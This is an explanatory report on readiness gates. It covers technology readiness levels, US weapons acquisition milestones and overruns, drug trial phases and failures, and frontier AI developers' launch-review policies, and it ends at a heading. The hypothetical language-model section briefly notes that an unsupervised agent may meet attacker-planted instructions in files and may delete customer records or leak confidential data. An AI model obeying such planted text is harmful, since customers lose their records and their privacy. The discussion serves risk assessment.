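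Each technology has a TRL Card, a summary that passes from one group to the next. Lavin and colleagues include one for a model that helps specialists examine brain tissue for cancer. The model had reached level 4, with accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. The card also records limits that builders tend not to write down: a human expert must take part, nobody has validated the model for other diseases, and a change of imaging source would require complete retraining. The same underlying method was also being developed to find defects in metal surfaces in factories, and from level 6 the medical version was developed separately.

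Lavin and colleagues support the framework with cases from their own experience, which show that teams can use it but not that it prevents failures. The framework also assumes that reviewers can see a team's internal records. *RAIL* (2026) instead uses a classifier to assign AI readiness levels automatically.

Medical researchers use adapted scales to grade published studies, but their definitions differ. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* places a model tested on past patient data from within one study at level 4, while *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* gives level 5 to models tested on clinical data. The brain stimulation review had two people rate every study independently and used the lower level when the evidence was unclear. Developers of scales for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software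 tools) have done less to check their scores. *AgentStripes* (2026) examined maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found none that reported how often assessors agreed on a level. It also proposes its own scale, which has no published validation.

In *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management*, Li and Ye (2026) scored tasks instead of technologies. They rated 127 tasks in financial-services IT by how ready each was for a language-model agent to take over. Their scoring has a floor, so high scores on other criteria cannot make a task with the heaviest compliance burden look easy to automate. They found some evidence that scoring individual tasks gave better predictions than scoring broader activities, but did not claim to have proved it.

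### One language model, three scores

The case for scoring uses is especially clear with language models, because a developer can sell the same trained model for very different work. The invented records below describe one model offered in three ways. The levels follow the Defense Department's definitions for software, which GAO reprints.

| Use | What the developer has shown | Level |
|---|---|---|
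| Chat | The public has used the finished service for six months, and errors stayed within limits set before launch | 9 |
| Supervised coding | Programmers at several firms used a prototype on their own code and read every change before accepting it; the final product has not completed its tests | 7 |
| Unsupervised long tasks | The model worked alone for hours in a simulated company network; engineers tested its permission controls only against imitation accounts | 5 |

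The model is identical in all three rows, but the systems around it differ. In the coding product, the programmer who reads each change is part of what the developer tested. If a firm stops reading the changes to save time, it is using a system that the developer did not test. The months of successful coding show that programmers and the model together produced acceptable software, but not how much damage the model's mistakes would have done if nobody had caught them.

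Long unsupervised tasks add stresses that chat hardly tests. A small error in the first hour can spoil everything that follows, a file may contain instructions planted by an attacker, and the model may have access to accounts where a mistake is hard to undo. A relevant environment has to include these risks. If the developer had tested the model only on standard problems, level 4 would be a generous rating, however high the model's score.

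A single score can't describe the whole model. The three scores average 7, which would indicate a prototype proven in real use, but that describes only the coding product. Taking the lowest score would put a chat service with six months of good results at level 5. GAO's lowest-score rule makes sense for parts that have to work together in one system, but these uses are separate, so each needs its own score and decision.

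The 9 for chat means only that the service did what the developer intended under the conditions of those six months. A thoroughly reliable model can still help a user commit a crime, which is not a use the developer intended. GAO says that a readiness assessment does not measure how large a risk is. To make a launch decision, a developer would need separate criteria for harm and would have to test the safeguards against people trying to defeat them.

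Testing the unsupervised product also puts other people at more risk than testing the solar array, whose owner bears most of the loss if a prototype fails in orbit. To reach level 7, the product has to work in real conditions, with real accounts and files, where a failure may delete a customer's records or send confidential data to a stranger. The developer therefore has to limit what the model can reach before it can safely collect the evidence for a higher score.

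## What happened when defence programmes started with immature technology

A readiness score is useful at a gate only if low scores predict later problems. Most of the evidence that they do comes from American weapons programmes. For more than 25 years, GAO has compared how ready these programmes' technology was at the start with their later costs and delivery dates.

### Milestones A, B and C

A major American weapon passes three main gates. At Milestone A, an official called the milestone decision authority allows a programme to begin maturing its technology and comparing designs. Milestone B begins full development, in which a contractor designs the weapon in detail. Milestone C begins low-rate production, in which the factory makes small numbers of the weapon while it sorts out its methods, and the armed forces get real weapons to test. Military crews then carry out operational testing,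 using the weapon in conditions close to combat. In 1983 Congress created an independent office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee these tests. A major programme cannot move to full-rate production until the director has reported on them.

Congress has recently loosened Milestone B. In December 2024 it dropped the requirement that the official certify that the technology has worked in a relevant environment. Under the present U.S. Code, the official only has to confirm that this was among the factors considered. Congress also removed the national security waiver, along with the requirement that budget documents flag every programme that had received one. An official who finds that the technology has not been demonstrated can apparently approve the programme anyway, as long as a signed record of the decision reaches Congress within 15 days. Congress shortened the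 list of factors in December 2025 but kept the one on demonstrated technology, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs*. Programme managers must still report any change that undermines the basis for an approval, and the official may then rescind the approval.

### The 1999 study

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) assigned readiness levels to 23 technologies from military and commercial projects and compared each level with what happened after product development began. One of the worst cases was the Army's brilliant antiarmor submunition, a small gliding weapon designed to be released from a missile and find tanks by their sound and heat. Its key technologies were at levels 2 and 3 when development began, so some were still ideas without experiments behind them. Its cost grew by 88% and its schedule slipped by 62%. The Comanche helicopter's technologies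 were at levels 3 to 5, and its cost and schedule both roughly doubled. A Hughes satellite with a new solar array at level 6 had no overrun, and neither did a Jaguar car with voice controls at level 8.

In the successful projects, managers identified the gap between what the product needed and what the technology could do, and closed it before product development began. GAO thought two conditions made this possible. The first was a suitable environment for maturing technology, in which a research organisation rather than the product manager was responsible for the work, and managers could take more time or relax the requirements so that an existing technology would do. The second was support for the managers, who had disciplined processes, good information, standards for readiness and the authority to insist on them. Where the requirements were rigid, product managers had little choice but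 to accept immature technology.

GAO recommended that programmes bring technology to readiness level 7 before committing to a cost and schedule, and that product managers be able to refuse technology that was not ready. The Defense Department agreed with much of this. In 2003 it adopted guidance calling for technology that had already worked in a relevant environment or, preferably, an operational one. GAO lists all its recommendations from the study as implemented.

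The submunition's later history shows how hard it is to say what caused an overrun. Officials relaxed its performance criteria in 1995. GAO's *Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition* (1997) then warned that a decision to start low-rate production would come before a crucial technical demonstration. GAO later reported that the programme's total cost had risen from $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion, and that each submunition would cost 80% more to buy. Programme officials blamed technical difficulties, but also poor estimates, a longer schedule and smaller orders. A smaller order raises the price of each weapon even if the technology works, because the fixed costs are spread over fewer weapons.

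### Larger samples and a new aircraft carrier

In its 2006 annual assessment, GAO found that development costs had grown by about 5% on average in programmes that started with mature technology and by about 35% in those that did not. Around 2020, its analysts also ran statistical tests on what GAO calls knowledge-based practices, such as proving technology before development and testing a full prototype before settling the design. Only some of these practices were associated with smaller overruns. The tests covered at most a few dozen programmes, too few to separate the practices' effects from each other or from the difficulty of each project.

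The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford is a later example. The Navy signed the main construction contract in 2008, while engineers were still developing the ship's electromagnetic catapults, its gear for stopping aircraft as they land, and its weapons elevators. The Navy expected the ship to cost about $10.5 billion, but it cost about $13 billion. The shipyard delivered the carrier in 2017 with none of its 11 weapons elevators ready for use, and handed over the last one in December 2021. Engineers had to fix the elevators inside a finished hull, where design faults are slow and expensive to correct.

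### Concurrency and the F-35

Concurrency means starting production before testing ends. It brings a weapon into service sooner if testing reveals no serious faults. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the design and repair every weapon it has already built.

The F-35 fighter is the largest example. Production began in 2007, when flight testing had barely started. Development flights continued until 2018, and operational tests ended in 2023. By the time the Defense Department approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. Frank Kendall, then the department's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice" in 2012.

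In 2013 GAO put the cost of retrofits at about $1.7 billion for aircraft from the first ten production contracts, less than 1% of the nearly $400 billion that the department then expected to pay for the whole fleet. That might have been a fair price if early production had brought useful aircraft into service years sooner. Losing the ability to stop was more serious. Hundreds of aircraft, several allied air forces and a large network of suppliers depended on the programme before testing was over, so a bad result could change the design but could hardly end the purchase.

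### Does immature technology cause the overruns?

Ambitious programmes may use immature technology and also overrun for other reasons. The Comanche and the submunition were meant to do things no weapon had done before, while the Jaguar was a car with some new features. A more recent comparison has the same problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) praises the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX updates an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so it would probably have been easier to build than a new design whatever rules the Air Force followed.

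Mature technology alone is not enough. The Navy based its Constellation frigate on a ship already in service with European navies, then spent years changing the design. In November 2025 it cut the order from 20 ships to two.

The way GAO measures overruns also favours programmes that start late. Suppose a new sensor takes four years to mature and the weapon around it then takes six years to develop. A laboratory team costs $50 million a year and a full development programme costs $500 million a year. If the programme starts immediately, with a plan for six years and $3 billion, and has to wait for the sensor, it takes ten years and costs $5 billion, an overrun of 67% in both time and money. If the sensor matures in the laboratory first, the department spends $200 million there and then $3 billion on a programme that finishes on time. Waiting saves $1.8 billion because a large team is not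 standing idle, but the weapon arrives in the same year, and the schedule overrun disappears only because it is measured from a later start.

An early start looks better if half the development work does not depend on the sensor. Engineers can do that half while the sensor matures and finish the weapon in seven years for $3.5 billion. It arrives three years sooner than under the cautious plan but costs $300 million more. GAO would still count the programme as over budget and a year late. If the sensor never works, the cautious plan loses $200 million and the early start loses up to $2 billion.

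There are also reasons to doubt the ratings. The Defense Department did not yet use readiness levels when the submunition entered development, so somebody had to assign its scores afterwards, and people who know that a technology caused trouble may remember it as less ready than it seemed at the time. GAO also has an interest in the result, since it has recommended mature technology for decades and grades programmes on whether they follow its advice. It does revise that advice, and a presentation of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2025 describes its criteria as moving from step-by-step development towards short, repeated cycles of design and testing.

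The evidence is therefore good enough to treat immature technology as a warning, and the example above shows why a large team waiting for an invention would be expensive. But an official could not use this evidence to estimate how much a particular programme would save by waiting for the technology to mature.

### Why programmes pass the gate anyway

Officials have had this warning since 1999, and programmes still start with immature technology. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2000) attributes this to competition for funds among new weapons, in which programmes that promise high performance soon and at a low price have the best chance. Managers who admit that their technology needs four more years may lose funding to those who are less candid. GAO argued that earlier reforms had failed because they did not change these incentives.

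Competition for funding can produce overruns even if everyone is honest. Some programmes' cost estimates will be too low by accident, and officials are more likely to fund those programmes because they look like better value. The chosen programmes therefore overrun on average, even when their technology is mature.

A programme also becomes harder to cancel as it grows. After cutting the Constellation order, the Navy planned to spend $2.0 billion to find other work for the shipyard and to train and keep its workers. Rejecting the programme before a shipyard was involved would have cost much less.

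### The case for going faster

The reformers who took over the Defense Department in 2025 focus on a different failure, slow delivery. According to GAO, the 43 major programmes that have reached a first usable capability took 11 years on average to get there, and another 17 are expected to take more than 12. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. A soldier who waits a decade for a better weapon has to fight with the old one, and the new one may be obsolete when it arrives. Slow gates can therefore lead to deaths too, although these never appear in a programme's accounts.

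Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of the acquisition system. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The department's strategy from the same month still includes readiness assessment. It proposes plans for maturing technology in rapid programmes, but suggests that assessments during prototyping could cover only whether the parts work together.

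These rapid programmes use the middle tier of acquisition, a route that is meant to produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. By law they do not count as major defence acquisition programmes, whatever they cost, so the Milestone B rule does not apply to them. GAO found that 18 of the 40 costly programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, some of it at level 3 or 4. Of eight such programmes still on the route, seven have technology that needs more work before anyone can use it. Eleven programmes had not identified their critical technologies when they began. The Army took seven years to identify those for its XM30 infantry vehicle, and then rated several immature.

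These figures look somewhat worse because GAO counts even level 6 as immature, except in satellites. A prototype that never reaches the field is also not always a failure. If a small team finds out in three years that a missile will not work, and nobody has built a factory for it, the spending has produced useful knowledge. But the reformers promised weapons, and skipping a gate does not make a sensor mature faster. In July 2026 GAO recommended that rapid programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed, as it largely had with similar advice in 1999.

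### Cuts to the test office

An organisation that accepts more risk at the start needs good tests later, because they are its remaining chance to find a fault before troops depend on the weapon. But in May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the operational test office. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that he said some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to the armed forces, and that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials said the cuts could speed up weapons but risked the loss of independent oversight.

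GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active rapid programmes, and its staff told GAO that the services could use the rapid route to avoid tests they would otherwise have to run. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it identified no case of this happening.

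Outsiders also have less chance to check, because by August 2026 the office had removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a real risk, and Congress still receives the reports. But two members, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, objected that publication helps get critical faults fixed before they injure or kill service members.

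## Drug development phases and what each one permits

Unlike the maker of the F-35, a drug company cannot deliver its product early. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars a company from selling a drug commercially, test-marketing it or promoting it as safe or effective until the American regulator approves it. Each phase of testing before approval usually exposes more people to the drug than the previous phase.

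### One pill, from animals to patients

Suppose a company, called the sponsor, is developing a pill to prevent migraines. It first gives the pill to animals to find out what damage it does and at what dose, and uses the results to choose a starting dose for people. It then sends an investigational new drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application contains the animal results, manufacturing information, any earlier human data and a detailed plan, or protocol, for each trial. An ethics board, which has to protect participants' rights and safety, must also approve each trial.

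FDA has 30 days to object to an investigational new drug (IND) application. If it doesn't, the application takes effect and the trial can begin. FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one already running. The sponsor then can't give the drug to anyone new, and existing participants normally have to stop taking it. FDA describes holds as rare, but Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that the agency was issuing hundreds of hold letters a year.

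The numbers for the first three phases below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*.

| Step | Question | People exposed | What the sponsor must know first | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Is any dose safe enough to try in people? | None | Why the drug might work | Sponsor |
| IND | May people take it in a trial? | None | Its effects in animals, how to make it, and how to run the trial | Sponsor, ethics board, FDA |
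| Phase 1 | What doses do people tolerate, and how does the body process the drug? | Usually 20 to 80 | A justified starting dose | Sponsor, ethics board, FDA |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to help patients, and what are the common side effects? | Up to several hundred | Tolerable doses and how long the drug stays in the body | The same, often advised by a data monitoring committee |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Several hundred to several thousand | Early evidence that it works | The same, usually advised by a data monitoring committee |
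| Marketing application | Is the evidence good enough to sell it? | No new trial needed | The results of the trials | Sponsor, FDA |
| Phase 4 | What happens in ordinary use? | Several thousand in studies, and everyone with a prescription | Enough to have won approval | Sponsor, FDA |

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who can compare the results of patients on the drug with those of the other patients, which the sponsor and the doctors usually can't do. It recommends stopping a trial if the drug is clearly harmful, clearly useless or so effective that withholding it would be wrong, but the sponsor normally makes the formal decision. The independent board in Pfizer's torcetrapib trial was one such committee.

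FDA's review becomes more demanding as trials grow. In Phase 1, FDA focuses on participants' safety. From Phase 2 onwards, it also considers whether a trial can answer its question, since one that can't would expose patients to risk needlessly. At these later phases, it can put a trial on hold if the design is "clearly deficient", according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

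The sponsor and FDA also agree in advance on the endpoint, the measurement that will decide whether the drug has worked. For the migraine pill, it might be the change in monthly migraine days after 12 weeks. Suppose the sponsor instead measured 20 unrelated outcomes and chose the best one afterwards. If the pill did nothing and each outcome had a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

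Some outcomes take years to measure, so researchers may use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that they expect to predict the outcome patients care about. AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, which examines drug regulation for lessons about AI, gives tumour shrinkage as an example. Endpoints suit drugs because a sponsor claims that its product treats a particular condition. AI Now Institute points out that developers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make such specific claims.

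If the Phase 3 results are good, the sponsor applies to sell the pill. A first trial can start if FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but the sponsor can't sell the pill until FDA approves it. The stricter rule for sales seems sensible, because a mistake at this stage can affect millions of people rather than a few dozen closely watched volunteers. FDA's staff review the data themselves, sometimes with advice from an outside committee, and can attach conditions to an approval, such as further trials or limits on distribution.

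### How many candidates each phase stops

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry association, and two partner firms calculated drug success rates for 2011 to 2020. About 52% of drugs in Phase 1 went on to Phase 2, 29% of those in Phase 2 went on to Phase 3, and 58% of those in Phase 3 reached a marketing application. Regulators approved 91% of the applications. Multiplying the four rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 about an 8% chance of reaching the market.

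Newer figures are lower. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives 47%, 28%, 55% and 92% for 2014 to 2023, or 6.7% overall. An analysis published in 2014 put the overall chance at 10.4%, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. The decline may mean that the gates have become stricter or that companies are trying riskier ideas, but we can't tell which from the rates alone.

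At the 2011–2020 rates, if 1,000 drugs enter Phase 1, about 480 stop there, 370 stop in Phase 2, 63 in Phase 3 and 8 at the final review. FDA approves most drugs that reach the final review because sponsors know roughly what evidence it will want and have little reason to pay for an application that will fail. Most drugs that fail are therefore stopped earlier, usually by their sponsors.

High attrition shows that people at these gates regularly say no, unlike the managers Cooper complained about. It doesn't prove that they choose well, because a company that drew lots would also stop most of its drugs, and some companies drop good candidates when they run out of money. Stopping drugs early also keeps many patients from taking them. Suppose all 520 drugs that passed Phase 1 had gone straight into Phase 3, with 1,000 participants each, half of them taking the drug. Then 185,000 people would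 have taken the 370 drugs that were instead stopped after Phase 2 trials of a few hundred patients or fewer.

### The TGN1412 trial

In December 2005 a German company, TeGenero, asked the British regulator for permission to test an antibody called TGN1412 in healthy volunteers. The antibody stimulated T cells, which help direct the immune system, and TeGenero hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. One known danger was a cytokine storm, a sudden flood of immune signalling chemicals.

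The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs how the regulator and the ethics committee came to approve the trial. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the time between doses or the unspecified "appropriate measures" for dealing with a cytokine storm. The assessor called the balance of benefit and risk for the volunteers favourable, although they were healthy and could expect no medical benefit. The ethics committee asked sensible questions about payment, screening and an information sheet that was too technical, and requested an immunologist's opinion. The only reply that dealt directly with the trial's design was on TeGenero's own notepaper and described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low.

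On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, began giving six men a trial drug and two a placebo. *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* reports that the regulator and the ethics committee had allowed an interval of only ten minutes between men. The first infusion was at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after dosing, so staff had little chance of seeing the first man fall ill before they treated the others. By midnight all six men given the drug needed intensive care. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* reported later that year that all six had multiple organ failure. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

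A government inquiry led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, concluded that the laboratory and animal studies met the regulatory requirements but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*. TeGenero had calculated the starting dose from one that seemed harmless in animals, but the drug was far more potent in people. Government scientists later reproduced the reaction in human cells, so a suitable test was possible, but nobody had required one.

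According to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, the inquiry recommended that in similar trials researchers give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to appear. The Royal Statistical Society's working party wanted every protocol to justify the interval between volunteers and state how long the laboratory results would take. If researchers had waited a day between the first two doses of TGN1412, one man would probably have fallen ill instead of six. Reviewers can overlook a danger, as they did here, so a trial also needs points at which staff must check the latest results before they give anyone else the drug.

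### The rule of three

Even if all six men had stayed well, the trial would have shown very little about how safe TGN1412 was. The rule of three is a simple calculation of how much we can infer when nobody in a trial suffers a particular harm.

Suppose a drug causes the harm in a proportion *p* of the people who take it. Each patient then has a 1 − *p* chance of avoiding it, and if the patients' risks are independent, the chance that all *n* avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a trial with no cases would be even less likely.

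To find the limit, we solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 80 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 27. This upper limit falls to 1 in 100 after 300 people and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. The approximation is poor for six people, and the exact formula gives a limit of 39%.

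A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 patients can't rule out a harm that affects 1 in 2,000. The chance that such a trial contains no cases is (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. If a million people later take the drug, about 500 of them will suffer the harm. The sponsor would need to give the drug to 6,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Phase 3 trials have 300 to 3,000 participants, according to FDA's guide, and often only half of them take the drug. A trial of 3,000 people that finds no cases may therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only harms more common than about 1 in 500.

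One case may also be too few to show that a drug causes harm. A single heart attack among 3,000 middle-aged patients is almost no evidence against the drug, because some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. The calculation also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial and that the harm appears before the trial ends. Phase 4 studies and reports from doctors are needed to find harms that are rarer, take longer to appear, or affect people the trials left out.

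### Trials that merge the phases

American rules have long allowed the phases to overlap, and some newer trials merge them. In an adaptive trial, researchers use early results to change the rest of the trial, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. A seamless trial runs two phases under one protocol, which saves time because the sponsor doesn't have to stop, write a new plan and recruit again. A seamless trial of the migraine pill might test four doses in 400 patients and then the best one in 1,500 more. The early patients on that dose would count towards the final result, so the trial would need fewer patients overall.

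The drawback is that luck affects the choice of dose. If all four doses are useless, one of them will still look best. If each has a 2.5% chance of passing a separate comparison with a placebo by luck, the chance that at least one passes is up to 10%. Statisticians can correct for this if they know in advance how the researchers will choose. Bird and colleagues note that regulators therefore don't allow flexible designs in Phases 2 and 3 without explicit rules for making changes, and argue that Phase 1 needs similar safeguards.

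One example is a trial in Rennes, France, of a drug called BIA 10-2474. The sponsor had obtained one approval for both a single-dose stage and a stage in which volunteers took a dose every day for ten days. With separate applications, it would have had to show the regulator the results of the first stage before starting the second. The protocol didn't specify the daily doses, and the trial's own safety committee, which didn't have to be independent, approved each increase.

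In January 2016 the fifth group on daily doses was taking 50 mg, up from 20 mg in the previous group. On the fifth day one man went to hospital with blurred vision and a severe headache. The next morning staff gave the others their sixth dose. The first man died a week later, and the other five people taking the drug all went to hospital, one as a precaution. The protocol's guideline for halting dose increases was weak because some of its criteria required significant changes in six people in a group, and only six in each group received the drug.

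A separate review might not have prevented the death, since two separate bodies had approved the TGN1412 trial. But a sponsor that merges two stages removes a point at which outsiders would have seen new evidence, and something has to replace it. A rule written in advance can do so if it specifies the doses and which results will stop the trial. Bird and colleagues suggest that regulators approve such trials in stages, which would let researchers adapt the design without leaving later doses unspecified.

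### One pivotal trial or two

A pivotal trial is one that a sponsor relies on to show its drug works. From the 1960s, FDA's standard was two pivotal trials. In 1997, Congress allowed approval based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and many recent drugs, especially for cancer, have been approved this way. In February 2026, FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and one of his senior deputies, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for all new drugs. The confirmatory evidence might come from laboratory work on how the drug acts or from results in a related disease.

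The usual argument for two pivotal trials is statistical. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. Prasad and Makary (2026) give these figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, but they argue that the risk of a lucky pass matters most when companies test drugs with little reason to think they will work. Companies now understand much better how their drugs act in the body, and a second pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years. A poor comparison treatment or a badly chosen endpoint can also mislead the FDA however many trials there are, so Prasad and Makary would have reviewers examine one trial more closely.

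A second trial also stops some effective drugs. The table assumes 1,000 candidates and trials that detect 90% of effective drugs. It leaves out confirmatory evidence.

| Candidates that work | Trials required | Good drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 450 | 12 or 13 |
| 500 | 2 | 405 | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 22 or 23 |
| 100 | 2 | 81 | Fewer than 1 |

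If half the candidates work, requiring only one trial lets through 45 more good drugs and about 12 more useless ones. If one in ten works, it lets through 9 more good drugs and about 22 more useless ones, and a fifth of the drugs that pass do nothing. The case for one trial therefore depends on how many candidates work when they reach Phase 3. More than half of the candidates that reach Phase 3 go on to a marketing application, which suggests that most are not useless and supports Prasad and Makary's argument.

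Prasad and Makary's confidence in biological evidence is harder to accept. Sponsors usually have a plausible account of how a drug works before they begin Phase 2, yet about 70% of drugs fail in that phase. Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol readings, but patients taking it died at a higher rate. Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and that later had a visible effect on national death rates. A drug that powerful would easily have passed a second trial, and requiring two trials matters more for drugs with modest effects. Prasad and Makary accept part of this, saying FDA may still require more than one trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the endpoint is a surrogate.

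In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Makary also said that one well-designed trial could have the same statistical power as two. That is possible if FDA applies a stricter test. To cut the risk of an ineffective drug passing by chance to 6 in 10,000, and still be as likely as two trials to pass a good drug, one trial would need about 1.6 times as many patients as an ordinary one, which is a fifth fewer than two trials need. Prasad and Makary's article sets no such threshold. A single large trial would also give less protection against mistakes that affect the whole trial, such as a faulty laboratory method, because there would be no second team that might avoid them.

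Former FDA officials also raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the change, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) questioned whether the change would produce the surge in drug development that Prasad and Makary expect, because single-trial approvals were already familiar. Prasad and Makary answer that defaults influence what companies and reviewers do. If they are right, the change could matter most in fields where FDA has usually wanted two trials and has the least experience of relying on one.

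The second trial also provides evidence about safety. If two trials each give the drug to 1,500 people and nobody suffers a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 500 for one trial. Prasad and Makary say that FDA is introducing the new default together with a programme to collect better data on drugs already on the market. More of the evidence about rare harms would then come from patients outside trials.

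## How frontier AI developers review a launch

A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, but a frontier AI developer mostly decides for itself whether to release a model. Before a release, it holds a launch review to decide who may use the model and with what protections, following a policy that it wrote and can change. OpenAI's reviews are worth examining closely because in 2026 the company released one model that it considered exceptionally dangerous and then held back the next.

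OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For each ability, OpenAI sets two levels of danger, called capability thresholds, at which it requires stronger safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests, monitoring its use and restricting access.

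A model reaches the lower threshold, High, in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and it must also have them during development if the model is Critical.

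A review begins with automated tests. OpenAI sets a score for each test beforehand, and a model that reaches the score may have crossed the threshold. The testers use a version of the model that refuses almost nothing and give it the best available tools to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They still treat the result as a minimum, since somebody may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

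Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that experts need to examine it more closely. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

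OpenAI added to this procedure in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, requires staff to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that justification fail. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to each next stage, so the process OpenAI describes is now a stage-gate process.

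### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares them. Their shared elements include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which abilities to track.

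Anthropic, which develops Claude, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. It dropped that pledge in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. The argument for this change is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. But a Risk Report is a disclosure, so it works as part of a gate only if someone at Anthropic has to hold a model back when the report is bad.

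OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches one, an internal governance body reviews the argument that the model is safe enough before the company makes it generally available. Meta's 2025 framework told staff not to release a model that reached its high threshold until they had reduced the risk, and to stop developing one that reached its critical threshold. Senior leaders made the decision. One limit in xAI's 2025 framework was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests it is supposed to refuse. Staff can easily check a number like that,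 but whoever chooses the requests decides how hard the test is.

### GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

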